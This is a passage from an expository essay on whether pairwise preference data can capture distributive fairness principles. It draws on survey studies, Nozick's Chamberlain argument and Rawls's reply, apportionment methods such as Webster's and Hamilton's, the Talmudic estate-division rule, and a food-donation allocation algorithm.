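Flanigan and Si went back to the transcripts and coded them, by hand and with a language model, for signs of indecision such as hedging, self-correction, going back and forth, and calling a choice difficult. They found at least one sign in 18 of the 20 participants, and 8 of the 20 showed signs on at least two of their three comparisons. Keswani and colleagues had described only 6 participants as uncertain, so the figure depends a good deal on what counts as indecision.

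The comparisons were also hard by design. The interviewers built the first around a conflict between two features the participant had called relevant. They took the other two from an earlier study in which many people changed their answers when asked the same question again. Ordinary comparisons would probably produce less hesitation.

Hesitation isn't a sign of a hidden concern for the overall distribution either. One participant had to choose between a patient who would gain 10 years and had a dependent, and a patient who would gain 20 years and had none. The participant chose the first but said they "wouldn't sleep well" afterwards. The years gained and the dependent were both facts about the two patients, so separable principles could explain the conflict.

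More realistic models of how people reason about such pairs have the same limitation. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that can represent the shortcuts people described in the interviews, such as considering only whether a patient has dependents, not how many. It predicts kidney choices at least as well as earlier models. But its only inputs are the features of the two patients, so its prediction stays the same regardless of who gets the other kidneys.

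### When the survey forces an answer

A survey that offers only a and b forces undecided people to choose one. Flanigan and Si used simulations to estimate how much error this causes. In each simulated case, the rule picks one of five candidates, each scored from 0 to 1 on five features. The respondent has five principles, each favouring candidates who score high on one feature, and the learner estimates the weights of these principles. The learner assumes that every answer follows the Bradley–Terry model, but the respondent follows it only when they have a clear preference and otherwise uses one of the methods in the table. The figures are averages over 40 randomly chosen sets of weights.

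| How the respondent settles undecided questions | Average regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows the weightiest principle that gives a clear answer | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Average regret is the typical loss divided by the typical difference in value between the best and worst candidates. Worst-case regret is the largest loss the rule could cause in any one case, divided by the largest possible difference.

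The averages are low partly because the simulated respondents give distorted answers only when they are undecided between two fairly close candidates. With the thresholds Flanigan and Si chose, this happens only if the candidates' overall values are within 0.25 of each other, on a scale where the largest possible difference is 1. The distorted answers can still bias the learned weights, and the worst-case figures show how badly a biased rule can treat an unlucky candidate.

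Allowing respondents to say "undecided" made learning much faster. In one setting with moderate indecision, the learner that used these answers had an average regret of 0.03% after 25 questions. A learner that received only forced answers had a regret of 1.2%, even though its respondents followed the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. A third learner, which discarded the undecided answers, had a regret of 1.8%. Whether respondents could distinguish being torn from being indifferent made almost no difference. Forced answers did better only when respondents were undecided about most questions. Flanigan and Si caution that real people might choose "undecided" to save effort, which would reduce the benefit.

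These simulations don't test the fairness problem, because every principle in them is separable across cases. A simulated respondent may care about age or dependents, but cannot want an even division between two groups. The low average regrets therefore can't be used to estimate the loss for a committed egalitarian, which was close to the maximum in the earlier example with two goods.

### Voting for one seat at a time

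Elections provide evidence about how people choose when they know their separate choices will produce a combined result. Ratliff and Saari (2013), in *Complexities of electing diverse committees*, recount an election at Wheaton College in which every voter wanted a committee of women and men, but only men won. To explain how this can happen, they invent an election for three seats in which a man and a woman compete for each seat.

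| | Seat 1 | Seat 2 | Seat 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | Ann | David | Fred |
| Second voter | Bob | Carole | Fred |
| Third voter | Bob | David | Ellen |
| Winner | Bob | David | Fred |

Even when every ballot includes a woman, a man can win each seat by two votes to one. Ratliff and Saari calculate that if voters cast mixed ballots at random, a committee of three will be all male or all female about once in every 15 to 30 elections.

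The same thing can happen with pooled local comparisons. Suppose three respondents each divide three goods as evenly as they can, giving two to a and one to b, but each chooses a different good for b. Every good then has a 2–1 majority for a, so a score model that treats the goods separately gives all three to a. Here the data do contain the respondents' concern for balance, which anyone could see by reading one person's three answers together, but the learner loses it by counting the answers one good at a time.

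Ratliff and Saari propose a remedy that scores each ballot as a whole. If a ballot names two men and one woman, the woman receives as many points as the two men combined, and likewise with the sexes reversed. They prove that for three seats, only weights of this kind can always secure a mixed committee when every ballot is mixed.

Wheaton's voters also ranked all eight possible committees, which gives a direct test of whether they judged each seat separately. A voter who did so, and had a preference for every seat, would rank the committee with all their preferred candidates first and the one with all the rejected candidates last, so the two would have no members in common. For more than half of the voters, the first and last committees shared at least one candidate. Some of these voters may have been indifferent about a seat, but the result suggests that many cared about the combination.

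Some voters go further and adjust their votes to what they expect others to do. At the US National Academy of Sciences, members of one selection committee each vote for nine of about 20 candidates, and each wants at least two people from their own section to succeed. A member can protect these favourites by giving the remaining votes to a few strong candidates who will win anyway and to others with no chance. Ratliff and Saari report that when Saari counted the ballots in two years, some voters had clearly done this. A learner that treated their votes as judgements of merit would rank candidates with no chance above strong ones from other sections.

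Unlike most survey respondents, these voters knew how many places there were and could see all the candidates before they decided. Someone who answers one comparison at a time, without knowing how many will follow, has much less opportunity to aim for a balanced result.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests whether people's distributional principles disappear from local data, as the theorem predicts. A direct test would first find out which overall division each person wants, then ask them about the goods one at a time. If the theorem describes real people, those who want identical goods divided evenly should answer like people who don't care about equality, but less consistently.

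The order of the answers would help show what respondents were doing. Egalitarians who switched between a and b more often than chance were probably balancing their own answers. If they kept favouring the person they believed usually lost out, they were probably relying on an expected background. An even split without either pattern would fit both averaging and narrow bracketing. The experimenter could distinguish these two by using goods of unequal value. An egalitarian who averages would give each person the good that person values more, while one who narrowly reduces gaps would do the opposite.

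## Nozick on patterns and single steps

A defender of local comparisons might reply that if every decision is fair, the overall pattern is fair too, whatever it looks like. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known defence of a view like this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), though his subject was property and taxation. He argued that a state may not redistribute what people own to achieve a favoured distribution.

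### Historical, end-state and patterned principles

Under Nozick's entitlement theory, people are entitled to what they hold if they got it in the right way. They may have taken something unowned by legitimate means, received it from someone entitled to it, or recovered it after an injustice. The theory is historical because the justice of a distribution depends on how it came about. Under an end-state principle, it depends only on who has what. If one person has ten and another has five, swapping their holdings would leave the distribution equally just under such a principle.

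The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* illustrates the difference with three possible distributions of income.

| Distribution | A | B | C | Total | How it came about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 10 | 9 | 31 | B and C exploit A, almost as a slave, for one week a month |
| Second | 4 | 22 | 13 | 39 | A is B's slave, and C is the overseer |
| Third | 20 | 8 | 8 | 36 | A is free |

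Judging by the numbers alone, someone who wants the largest total will pick the second distribution, and an egalitarian will pick the first. Most people who read the last column will think both have missed something.

A patterned principle requires holdings to vary with some trait, such as need, effort or moral merit. Such a principle can also be historical. Distribution by moral merit is, since people earn merit by what they have done, but distribution by IQ is not. Nozick's entitlement theory is historical but not patterned, because no single trait explains who ends up with wages, gifts, inheritances and gambling wins. He also uses "pattern" to cover end-state principles, so his argument against patterns applies to them too.

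In these terms, egalitarianism is an end-state principle. Proportionality is patterned if the target shares follow a trait, such as each group's size or need. Equal treatment doesn't fit the scheme well, because it restricts how two decisions relate but leaves open who ends up with what.

Nozick counts giving someone more now to make up for less earlier as an end-state policy, even though it takes past amounts into account, because it ignores how people came by them. He would therefore not count a respondent who gives good 37 to b because a got the last three goods as relying on history.

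### The Chamberlain argument

Nozick asks readers to imagine that society has achieved their favourite distribution, D1, which might be complete equality. Wilt Chamberlain, a basketball star, then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket to his team's home games. The fans drop the money into a box with his name on it. A million people attend over the season, so Chamberlain collects $250,000, more than anyone else has.

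The new distribution, D2, does not fit the pattern. Yet everyone was entitled to their share under D1, and each fan chose to give Chamberlain 25 cents of it. People who stayed at home still have their whole share. Nozick asks how D2 could be unjust, and on what grounds a third party could claim any of Chamberlain's money.

Nozick concludes that no end-state or patterned principle "can be continuously realized without continuous interference with people's lives". To keep the pattern, someone must either stop people from making such transfers or keep taking the proceeds away. He separately considers whether this interference is wrong when he compares taxes on earnings to forced labour.

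He also admits that he may have put the point too strongly, since some very weak patterns might survive free exchange. He would have preferred to prove a theorem about which ones do. He conjectures that every pattern either is unstable or is one that the entitlement system already satisfies.

Nozick thinks it unrealistic to expect people to maintain a pattern voluntarily. Everyone would have to want the pattern above all else and coordinate with distant strangers. Each person would also need to know enough about what others were doing to see which of their own actions would upset the pattern. Someone who must decide about good 37 without knowing about the other 99 goods lacks the same kind of knowledge.

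### Checking one transfer at a time

The argument relies on a general claim: "Whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just." Nozick compares just steps to valid rules of inference, which yield only truths when applied to truths. A reader can check a proof line by line, and an auditor could check a million ticket sales the same way, looking for fraud or force in each, without ever adding up Chamberlain's income.

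Nozick notes that the comparison with logic fails at one point. A statement is true if someone could have deduced it from truths, even if nobody did. But a thief doesn't become entitled to stolen goods because the victims could have given them to him. The auditor therefore needs a record of what actually happened.

Such an audit can't establish that a pattern holds. Suppose the pattern is an even division of 100 goods between a and b. Moving one good from a to b restores the pattern if a has 51, but breaks it if a has 50. A sequence of transfers can also break a pattern even if nobody would object to any one of them. Few egalitarians would mind a single payment of 25 cents, but a million such payments to the same person would give that person $250,000.

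In a footnote, Nozick considers building the pattern into the steps. A rule might require anyone with more than the mean income to give the excess to people below the mean. Every legitimate transfer would then move society towards equality. But nobody could follow the rule without knowing the mean, which depends on everyone's income. Nozick calls such a principle "gimmicky" and would not accept it as a principle of transfer.

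He also asks whether one can check a distribution group by group. Under his addition condition, if the distribution on Earth is just and so is the one on a distant planet, the combined distribution must be just. The entitlement theory meets this condition, but strict equality doesn't, because everyone on Earth might have 10 while everyone on the other planet has 20.

The deletion condition requires a just distribution to remain just when we remove some people and their holdings. Strict equality meets this condition, but the difference principle does not. John Rawls defended that principle in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Nozick's main target. It favours the arrangement that makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. If we remove that group, the next group up becomes the worst off, and its members might have had more if the rich had less, even though the money could not have been transferred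 to the original bottom group.

### Testing principles on small cases

Rawls intended the difference principle only for the basic structure of society, meaning its main political and economic institutions, and did not accept small-scale counterexamples. Nozick still offers some, such as a family that spends its resources on its least fortunate child and helps the others only when doing so benefits that child. He thinks it obvious that a family should not do this. He also asks whether the principle would let a state take an eye from a sighted person to help a blind one.

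Nozick argues that people judge small situations more reliably than whole societies, which are too complicated to grasp. He allows that injustices in different parts of a society might cancel out. But he holds that if an ordinary part of society satisfies the most basic principle of justice, it ought to be just, and anyone who denies this must explain what is special about the whole. When familiar principles have surprising results on a large scale, he thinks the surprise can be a good reason to revise our judgement of the whole.

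Nozick is discussing what counts as evidence for a principle here, so this passage is closer to the problem of preference data than the Chamberlain argument. But it supports local comparisons less than it may seem to, because his example, though small, includes all the children in the family and the whole budget. A local comparison leaves out part of the situation, even when there are only two goods. One can therefore agree with Nozick about small cases and still think a question about a single good is a poor test of egalitarianism.

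### Rawls's reply

Rawls answered in "The Basic Structure as Subject", later included in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He argued that even if everyone starts from a fair position and each later agreement is fair on its own, the results accumulate, along with the effects of luck and social change. Eventually some people may have so much more wealth and opportunity than others that the two sides can no longer bargain on fair terms, although nobody has cheated.

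Rawls thought no practical rule for individuals could prevent this, because people can't foresee the combined effects of all their contracts. He therefore proposed a division of labour. Individuals follow relatively simple rules, such as those against fraud, and institutions keep the background fair through measures such as taxes on income and inheritance.

If Rawls is right, a ticket sale is a just step only if the background conditions are fair, and the auditor can't determine that by examining the sale. This problem arises even without appeal to a pattern.

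Rawls's approach also changes what Chamberlain was entitled to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a follower of Rawls would say that people are entitled to the lifetime income that the whole system of rules, including taxes, allows them. If the tax on the $250,000 is 70%, Chamberlain keeps $75,000 and loses nothing he was entitled to. The fans remain free to pay him. According to a lecturer's notes from Pomona College, a patterned principle need not forbid such exchanges, because "it just raises their taxes".

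Rawls added that people can in principle foresee these taxes. The best reply, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that economies change unpredictably, so a government that always wants the worst-off to have as much as possible will have to keep changing the rules, and each change will upset plans people made under the old ones. Rawls accepted that adjustments would always be necessary. Still, a taxpayer who knows that rates may change is in a better position than someone whose property the state seizes without warning. The interference is real but seems milder than Nozick's phrase suggests.

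### Cohen's and Nagel's objections

The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen raised several objections in *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995). One is that someone who pays 25 cents to see Chamberlain play has not necessarily agreed that Chamberlain should have $250,000 and the power over others that comes with it. Citizens who valued equality might refuse to pay if they considered the total. The people who stayed at home may also suffer, since they now live alongside someone much more powerful.

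Nozick anticipated the point about third parties. Any use of property can change other people's options, and he asks whether anyone would complain if the fans and Chamberlain had each spent their own money in ways that had the same effect. This is a reasonable defence of the fans' right to buy tickets, but it doesn't show that they prefer D2. A fan who stays away misses the game and reduces Chamberlain's income by only 25 cents, so even a committed egalitarian might go. Although a million ticket sales are good evidence that people wanted to watch basketball at that price, they are poor evidence of which distribution those people would choose.

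Cohen also attacked the claim about just steps. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, a rolling pin rolls out of one person's kitchen and into a neighbour's. The neighbour mistakes it for one lost long ago and keeps it. Nobody has acted unjustly, but the neighbour doesn't own the rolling pin. The entry answers that a just step, for Nozick, must transfer ownership as well as avoid injustice, and that such a transfer normally requires an informed and voluntary choice.

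That answer saves the claim but makes it less useful against Nozick's opponents. If a just step is one in which nobody does wrong, the rolling pin is a counterexample. If it is one that transfers full ownership, free of any later tax claim, Rawls can deny that the ticket sales were just steps. Nozick never spelled out the rules of transfer that would settle the matter.

Another objection is that protecting property also requires interference. Freiman, in *How Entrepreneurship and Private Enterprise Preserve Liberty*, illustrates Cohen's point with the example of someone who walks into Yankee Stadium without a ticket and is thrown out by force. If protecting property restricts freedom too, Nozick can't object to patterns merely because they require interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Nozick was pointing to a tension within patterned views, not just counting interferences.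 These views give people shares as a matter of justice and then override what they do with them. But this tension is serious only if a just share includes a right to pass it on untaxed.

Thomas Nagel questioned that right in his 1975 review, "Libertarianism Without Foundations", charging that Nozick began from an "unargued premise" about individual rights (quoted in *ASU Turns Forty, and Thomas Nagel Recants…Sort Of*). According to Mises Daily, a libertarian outlet, Nagel denies that people have property rights independently of society. If society defines property, the fans' shares under D1 may have come with limits on their use.

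Nozick conceded that he had no precise theory of the moral basis of rights. His best defence is an argument about the separateness of persons. A person may accept pain now for a greater benefit later, but when a state makes one person suffer for another's benefit, no larger being exists that gains overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Rawls used much the same argument against utilitarianism, so Nozick may have had as much foundation as Rawls. But two people who accept the argument can disagree about whether Chamberlain should pay tax.

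### Allocation rules and missing history

The parallel with local comparisons holds because patterned principles may not be separable across cases, whether those are transfers or awards. But Nozick objects to patterns because maintaining them restricts liberty. Flanigan and Si ask whether a learner can discover that someone wants a pattern, and that problem would remain even if maintaining the pattern restricted nobody.

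An allocation rule might not restrict anyone. In the running example, the 100 goods arrive without owners, and the recipients don't trade them. The rule can maintain an even division by giving the next good to whoever has fewer, without taking anything back. Nozick complains that patterned theories treat goods as if they had appeared from nowhere, but he allows that those theories might be useful if goods did appear that way. Food donations are more complicated, because the donors had a right to decide where the food went and the recipients may exchange it afterwards.

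His own theory is also vulnerable to missing information, as he shows in an argument against Rawls. Rawls asked which principles self-interested people would choose if they knew nothing about their own position in society. Nozick imagines students who have taken an exam and must agree on how to divide the total marks before seeing their grades. One principle gives each student the grade an impartial examiner awarded. Another reverses the list, so that the worst student gets the best student's grade. Students who know nothing about their own performance have no selfish reason to prefer either principle. Nozick concludes that a choice made without information about entitlements can't lead to a principle that depends on them.

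The same thing can happen in a local comparison. Suppose a and b both claim a bicycle, and the survey leaves out which of them bought it. A respondent who believes in entitlement and thinks a and b are equally likely to be the buyer will choose 50–50, as an egalitarian might.

This problem is easier to fix, however. If the survey names the buyer, someone who believes in entitlement can give a definite answer whatever happens to the other goods, and a score model can learn from that answer. An egalitarian would still need to know what else a and b were receiving.

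## Proportionality: what two-party comparisons can and cannot settle

Someone who believes in proportionality also needs to know what else a and b are receiving. With two recipients, we can calculate exactly how much this information matters. Suppose a rule covers N equally likely cases, each with one good to give to a or b, and a's target share is α. If a receives a share p, b misses its target by as much as a does, so the squared-error principle of Flanigan and Si gives the rule a value of −2(p − α)².

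Take one of these cases, and suppose that k of the other N − 1 goods go to a. Giving this good to a as well raises a's share from k/N to (k + 1)/N. Subtracting one value from the other gives

gap in favour of a = (4/N) × (α − (2k + 1)/(2N))

The midpoint between the two possible shares is (2k + 1)/(2N), so the principle favours a when this midpoint is below the target and b when it is above.

If the question leaves the other cases unspecified, a respondent who averages over all background rules expects a to get half of the other goods. The midpoint then averages 1/2, and the gap becomes (4/N)(α − 1/2). The example with two goods was the case N = 2. With ten goods and a target of 60%, the gap is 0.04 in favour of a on every good, so a score model gives all ten to a. That rule has a regret of 0.32, compared with 0.72 for giving none to a and zero for giving six to a.

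The percentage of answers for a does not reveal the target either, because it changes with the number of goods and with β, which measures how consistently the respondent answers. With ten goods and β = 10, this respondent picks a about 60% of the time, which matches the target only by coincidence. The figure is 69% with ten goods and β = 20, and 51% with 100 goods and β = 10.

### Stating the total

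Now suppose the question includes k. The respondent should answer "a" exactly when k + 1/2 is less than αN. With ten goods and a target of 60%, that means choosing a if a gets five or fewer of the others, and b otherwise. A rule that follows these answers gives six goods to a. In general, a receives the whole number of goods nearest to αN, which is the rounding rule that the American senator Daniel Webster proposed in 1832 for allocating seats in the House of Representatives.

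The order in which the goods arrive can still matter. If k is the number a has received so far and the respondent looks ahead to the final total of ten, a gets the first six goods and b gets the last four. A respondent who wants the shares to stay close to the target throughout should replace N with the number of goods given out so far, including the current one. The goods then go to a, b, a, b, a, a, b, a, b, a. Both sequences end at six to four, but b waits much longer for its first good in the first sequence.

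A survey that varies k can recover the target. At β = 10, the respondent who looks ahead to ten goods picks *a* 90% of the time when k is 0, 55% when it is 5, 45% when it is 6 and 20% when it is 9. This rate crosses 50% at k = αN − 1/2, so finding the crossing point gives α.

The learner can't infer from this why the respondent wants six goods to go to a. Someone with a target of one half who also puts a weight of 2/7 on simply favouring a can produce the same percentages at every k. But that person's best rule also gives six goods to a, so here the learner can get the rule right without knowing the reason.

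### Seats and divisor methods

Legislatures face the same problem with more than two recipients when they divide seats among states or parties. The United States was the first modern country to adopt sophisticated methods for this, according to *Apportionment and districting by Sum of Ranking Differences*. Many of the best-known methods are divisor methods, which hand out seats one at a time. Each seat goes to the state with the highest priority:

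priority = population / d(s)

Here s is the number of seats the state already holds, and d(s) is a number from s to s + 1 that grows with s. Webster's method uses d(s) = s + 1/2. If states a and b have 60% and 40% of the population, it awards seats in the order a, b, a, b, a, a, b, a, b, a.

The choice of d can change the result considerably. In an example from *A Mathematical Analysis of an Election System Proposed by Gottlob Frege*, six parties with 79, 7, 6, 3, 2 and 1 votes share 20 seats. The largest party's exact proportional share is 16.12 seats.

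| Method | d(s) | Seats for the six parties |
|---|---|---|
| Jefferson (D'Hondt) | s + 1 | 18, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Webster (Sainte-Laguë) | s + 1/2 | 17, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Huntington–Hill | √(s(s + 1)) | 15, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Adams | s | 14, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 |

All four methods could be called proportional. Jefferson's method favours large parties, while Adams's favours small ones and gives every party a seat before any party gets two.

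Under any of these methods, which of two states gets the next seat depends only on their populations and the seats each already holds. A respondent who knows the current seat totals could therefore compare the two states without considering any others. A score model can also represent these answers if it receives the totals. The score is the logarithm of the priority, log(population) − log(d(s)), and the state with the higher score gets the seat.

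The method also works outside politics. *Comparing two models that reduce the number of nephrology fellowship positions* uses the Huntington–Hill formula, which Congress has used for the House since 1941, to distribute training posts for kidney specialists among the American states. Each state first receives one post. Its priority for another then depends on its number of patients with kidney failure and on the geometric mean of its current number of posts and that number plus one.

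### Huntington's tests

Edward Huntington, a mathematician at Harvard, judged apportionments in the 1920s by comparing two states at a time. An apportionment passes his test if no transfer of a single seat between two states would make those two less unequal. The result depends on how one measures inequality.

Suppose two states with 145,000 and 855,000 people share ten seats. If the small state gets one seat, it has 145,000 people per seat and the large state has 95,000, a ratio of 1.53. If it gets two, the figures are 72,500 and 106,875, a ratio of 1.47. Someone who wants the smaller ratio will give the small state two seats.

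Someone else might compare seats per million people. If the small state gets one seat, it has 6.9 per million and the large state has 10.5, a difference of 3.6. If the small state gets two, the figures are 13.8 and 9.4, a difference of 4.4. By this measure, the small state should get only one seat.

Huntington showed that the ratio leads to the method now named after him and that the difference in seats per person leads to Webster's. Other measures lead to the methods of Jefferson, Adams and Dean. Some measures are unusable because, for certain populations, every apportionment fails the test.

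Huntington's approach could also be used in a survey. Suppose the small state holds one seat, the large state holds eight, and one seat is left to assign. A respondent who thinks in ratios should give it to the small state, and one who thinks in seats per person should give it to the large state. Neither answer is a mistake or a sign of favouritism. A learner would need questions like this one, where the two measures disagree, to tell the two kinds of belief in proportionality apart.

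### Hamilton's method and the eleventh seat

Alexander Hamilton, the first US Treasury secretary, proposed giving each state its exact share of seats rounded down, then giving the remaining seats to the states whose shares have the largest fractional parts. This method does not work by comparing pairs of states. Suppose three states have populations of 61, 60 and 21.

| Population | Exact share of 10 seats | Seats | Exact share of 11 seats | Seats |
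|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 4.30 | 4 | 4.73 | 5 |
| 60 | 4.23 | 4 | 4.65 | 5 |
| 21 | 1.48 | 2 | 1.63 | 1 |

When the house grows from ten seats to eleven, the smallest state loses one. This is called the Alabama paradox because, after the 1880 census, officials calculated that Alabama would get eight seats in a house of 299 but seven in a house of 300.

In both houses, the first and third states have six seats between them. The split is four to two in the smaller house and five to one in the larger, although neither state's population has changed. No fixed rule for dividing six seats between these two states can produce both results.

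This matters for preference data because the squared-error principle leads to Hamilton's method once there are more than two recipients. When k_a and k_b are the numbers of other goods that a and b receive, the gap in favour of a is

(2/N) × ((α_a − k_a/N) − (α_b − k_b/N))

The principle therefore gives each good to whoever is further below their target. Suppose the first state holds four seats, the third holds one, and one of them is to get another. In a house of ten, the first state is 0.30 of a seat below its exact share and the third is 0.48 below, so the third should get the seat. In a house of eleven, the shortfalls are 0.73 and 0.63, so the first should get it. If a survey gives the populations and the seats held but not the size of the house, respondents cannot work out which state should get the seat.

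With two recipients, the exact shares add up to a whole number, so rounding each to the nearest whole number allocates all the seats. Webster's and Hamilton's methods therefore agree, apart from ties. When a and b are the only recipients, respondents who follow Webster's method give the same answers as those who follow Hamilton's, so the learner can't tell from those answers what a respondent would want with three recipients.

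Hamilton's method has a further problem if goods keep arriving with no fixed end. In this example, it gives the third recipient two of the first ten food donations but only one of the first eleven, and the recipient may already have used both by then. Divisor methods avoid this because each extra donation goes to one recipient and leaves the other recipients' totals unchanged.

### What Balinski and Young proved

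Michel Balinski and Peyton Young's *Fair Representation* (1982) examines which of these difficulties a method can avoid. Its results center on two conditions. A method stays within quota if every state gets its exact share rounded either down or up. It is population monotone if a state whose population grows relative to another's never loses seats while the other gains them.

Balinski and Young proved that an apportionment method is population-monotone if and only if it is a divisor method, provided it treats all states alike, depends only on relative populations and gives exact shares whenever those are whole numbers. They also proved that no population-monotone method always stays within quota if there are at least four states and at least three more seats than states.

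The second result has a short proof. Consider seven seats and four states in two different years, with 100 people per seat both times.

| | First state | Second state | Third state | Fourth state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 501 | 67 | 67 | 65 |
| Second year | 399 | 200 | 50 | 51 |

Suppose a method stays within quota in both years. In the first year, the first state's exact share is 5.01, so it gets at least five seats. That leaves at most two for the other three states, so the fourth, the smallest, gets none. In the second year, the first state gets at most four seats and the second gets at most two. That leaves at least one for the last two states, and the fourth is now the larger of them, so it gets at least one.

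The first state has therefore lost a seat and the fourth has gained one, even though the first state grew from 7.71 to 7.82 times the fourth's population between the two years, so the method is not population monotone.

An apportionment method can satisfy house monotonicity, which rules out the Alabama paradox, without giving up quota. Balinski and Young's "quota method" satisfies both, according to a table in *A Mathematical Analysis of an Election System Proposed by Gottlob Frege*, but isn't population monotone. The table also shows that Webster's method always stays within quota when there are three states, unlike Jefferson's, Adams's and Huntington–Hill.

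A learner that gives each recipient a priority based only on its own claim and running total will therefore sometimes break quota. In the example with 20 seats, Jefferson's method gives the largest party 18, though its exact share is 16.12. No such priority can fully represent the view of a respondent who finds that unacceptable.

### Dividing an estate

The parties' claims may also add up to more than there is to divide, as with the creditors of a bankrupt company. The Talmud has a rule for two people holding one garment. If one claims all of it and the other claims half, the first gets three-quarters and the second a quarter, because the second has conceded half the garment and they split the disputed half equally.

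Another passage, about three creditors with claims of 100, 200 and 300, seems to follow no single principle.

| Estate | Claim of 100 | Claim of 200 | Claim of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33⅓ | 33⅓ | 33⅓ |
| 200 | 50 | 75 | 75 |
| 300 | 50 | 100 | 150 |

The division is equal in the first row, proportional in the last, and neither in the middle. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler explained the pattern in *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud* (1985). In every row, any two creditors divide their combined share exactly as the garment rule requires.

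When the estate is 200, the first two creditors have 125 between them. The creditor who claims 100 concedes 25 to the other, and they split the remaining 100 equally, so they get 50 and 75. The last two creditors have 150 between them, and each claims more than that, so they split it equally and get 75 each.

Aumann and Maschler proved that for any list of claims and any estate smaller than their total, exactly one division passes this check for every pair. To see why there can't be two, suppose there were. Both would divide the same estate, so some creditor A would get more in the second division and another creditor B would get less. Under the garment rule, B can get less only if the pair has less to divide, but then A can't get more.

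The unique division is easy to calculate. If the estate is at most half the total claims, everyone gets the same amount, except that nobody gets more than half their claim. If it is larger, everyone loses the same amount, except that nobody loses more than half their claim. With an estate of 400, the total loss is 200. The creditors lose 50, 75 and 75, so they receive 50, 125 and 225.

A learner given only the garment rule could therefore extend it to any number of creditors, but only by assuming that a division that is right for a group is also right for each pair within it.

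Another rule, which Barry O'Neill described in 1982, doesn't have this property. It assumes that the creditors arrive one at a time and that each takes as much of their claim as the estate still allows. Each creditor receives the average of what they would get across all possible orders of arrival. With two creditors, this gives the same answer as the garment rule. With the three creditors and an estate of 200, it gives 33⅓, 83⅓ and 83⅓ instead of 50, 75 and 75. Two respondents could therefore agree on every two-party question and still disagree about how to divide the estate among three creditors.

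### Consistency and its converse

The learner needs an assumption called consistency. A method is consistent if, after it divides something among a group, using it again to divide the combined share of any smaller group among its members leaves each member's share unchanged. The converse property is that if a division is right for every pair, it is right for the whole group.

Hamilton's method has neither property. Applied to the states of 61 and 21 alone, it would divide six seats four to two, but in the house of eleven it gives them five and one. Dividing the eleven seats as five, four and two agrees with Hamilton's method for every pair: it would give the first two states five and four of their nine seats, the first and third five and two of their seven, and the last two four and two of their six. Yet for all three states together, Hamilton's method gives five, five and one. Webster's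 method gives five, four and two.

The economist William Thomson calls the link between consistency and converse consistency the Elevator Lemma. If one rule is consistent, another is conversely consistent, and they agree on all two-party problems, they agree on all problems. The proof starts with the consistent rule's division for a large group. Each pair in the group gets what that rule would give the two alone, and the other rule would give them the same. Since the other rule is conversely consistent, it must also produce this division for the whole group.

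Young proved a stronger result for claims in 1987. Under any consistent rule that treats equal claims equally and makes no sudden jumps, each person's award depends only on their own claim and on one number common to everybody. The rule adjusts the common number until the awards add up to the estate. Balinski and Young proved a similar result for seats, about consistent methods that treat states alike and keep equally populous states within one seat of each other. Such a method is in effect a score model with running totals, because it must rank claims to the next seat by a number that depends only on a state's own population and seats.

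The argument for consistency is that two parties who each have a fair share of a larger whole should have no reason to reopen the division between themselves. But fairness may depend on how each party fares against the whole. Under the squared-error principle, dividing the eleven seats five, five and one is better than five, four and two, because the squared misses, measured in seats, add up to 0.59 rather than 0.63. A respondent who thinks this way isn't confused, and a learner that assumes consistency will misinterpret their answers. More two-party questions would not separate the two views, but one question about how to divide the eleven seats among all three states would.

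### Food donations with a record of past deliveries

Lee and colleagues have already used comparisons with running totals, in building a food donation algorithm with 412 Food Rescue. The organisation's dispatchers chose a recipient for each donation, often by convenience, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. According to Lee and colleagues, 412 Food Rescue wanted an algorithm partly to spread donations more evenly and partly because a dispatcher could have over 100 to assign on a busy day.

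The researchers recruited 23 participants from among donors, recipient organisations, volunteers and staff. In the first session, each answered 40 to 50 randomly generated questions about which of two organisations should receive a donation. The descriptions gave the travel time, the number of clients, and the poverty, income and food access in the area the organisation served. They also gave the weeks since the organisation's last donation and how many donations it had received in the past three months.

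The researchers used these answers to fit a linear score for each participant. Fifteen people also wrote their own scoring rules, giving points to each factor. When later asked to choose between the two, ten chose the model fitted to their comparisons and five chose their own rule. Among the 14 people who answered 50 new comparisons, the fitted models predicted an average of 83% of a participant's answers and the handwritten rules 78%.

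One participant chose his handwritten rule over the fitted model, even though the rule predicted 76% of his answers and the model predicted 90%. He thought that policy should come from principles, not from judgements about single cases. A staff member found that her handwritten rule gave more weight to poverty and income, while the comparisons made her think about daily operations. She chose the fitted model, saying that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. These two cases suggest that the format of a task can change which concerns people bring to it, even when the factors are the same.

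For each new donation, every participant's model ranked the possible recipients, and the algorithm combined the rankings using the Borda count. The staff's models had 46% of the votes. How much influence each respondent should have is a separate question of proportionality. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) studies this question, partly with the same data.

Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on records of 1,760 donations from five months of 2018 and compared it with the dispatchers' actual choices and with random selection. In the table, a Gini index of 0 means every organisation gets the same number of donations, and 100 means one organisation gets them all.

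| | Dispatchers | Algorithm | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 | 32 |
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 | – |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 | – |
| Median distance in miles | 6.15 | 5.5 | – |

The algorithm also sent more food to poorer areas. The median poverty rate where donations went was 21.6%, compared with 18.3% under the dispatchers.

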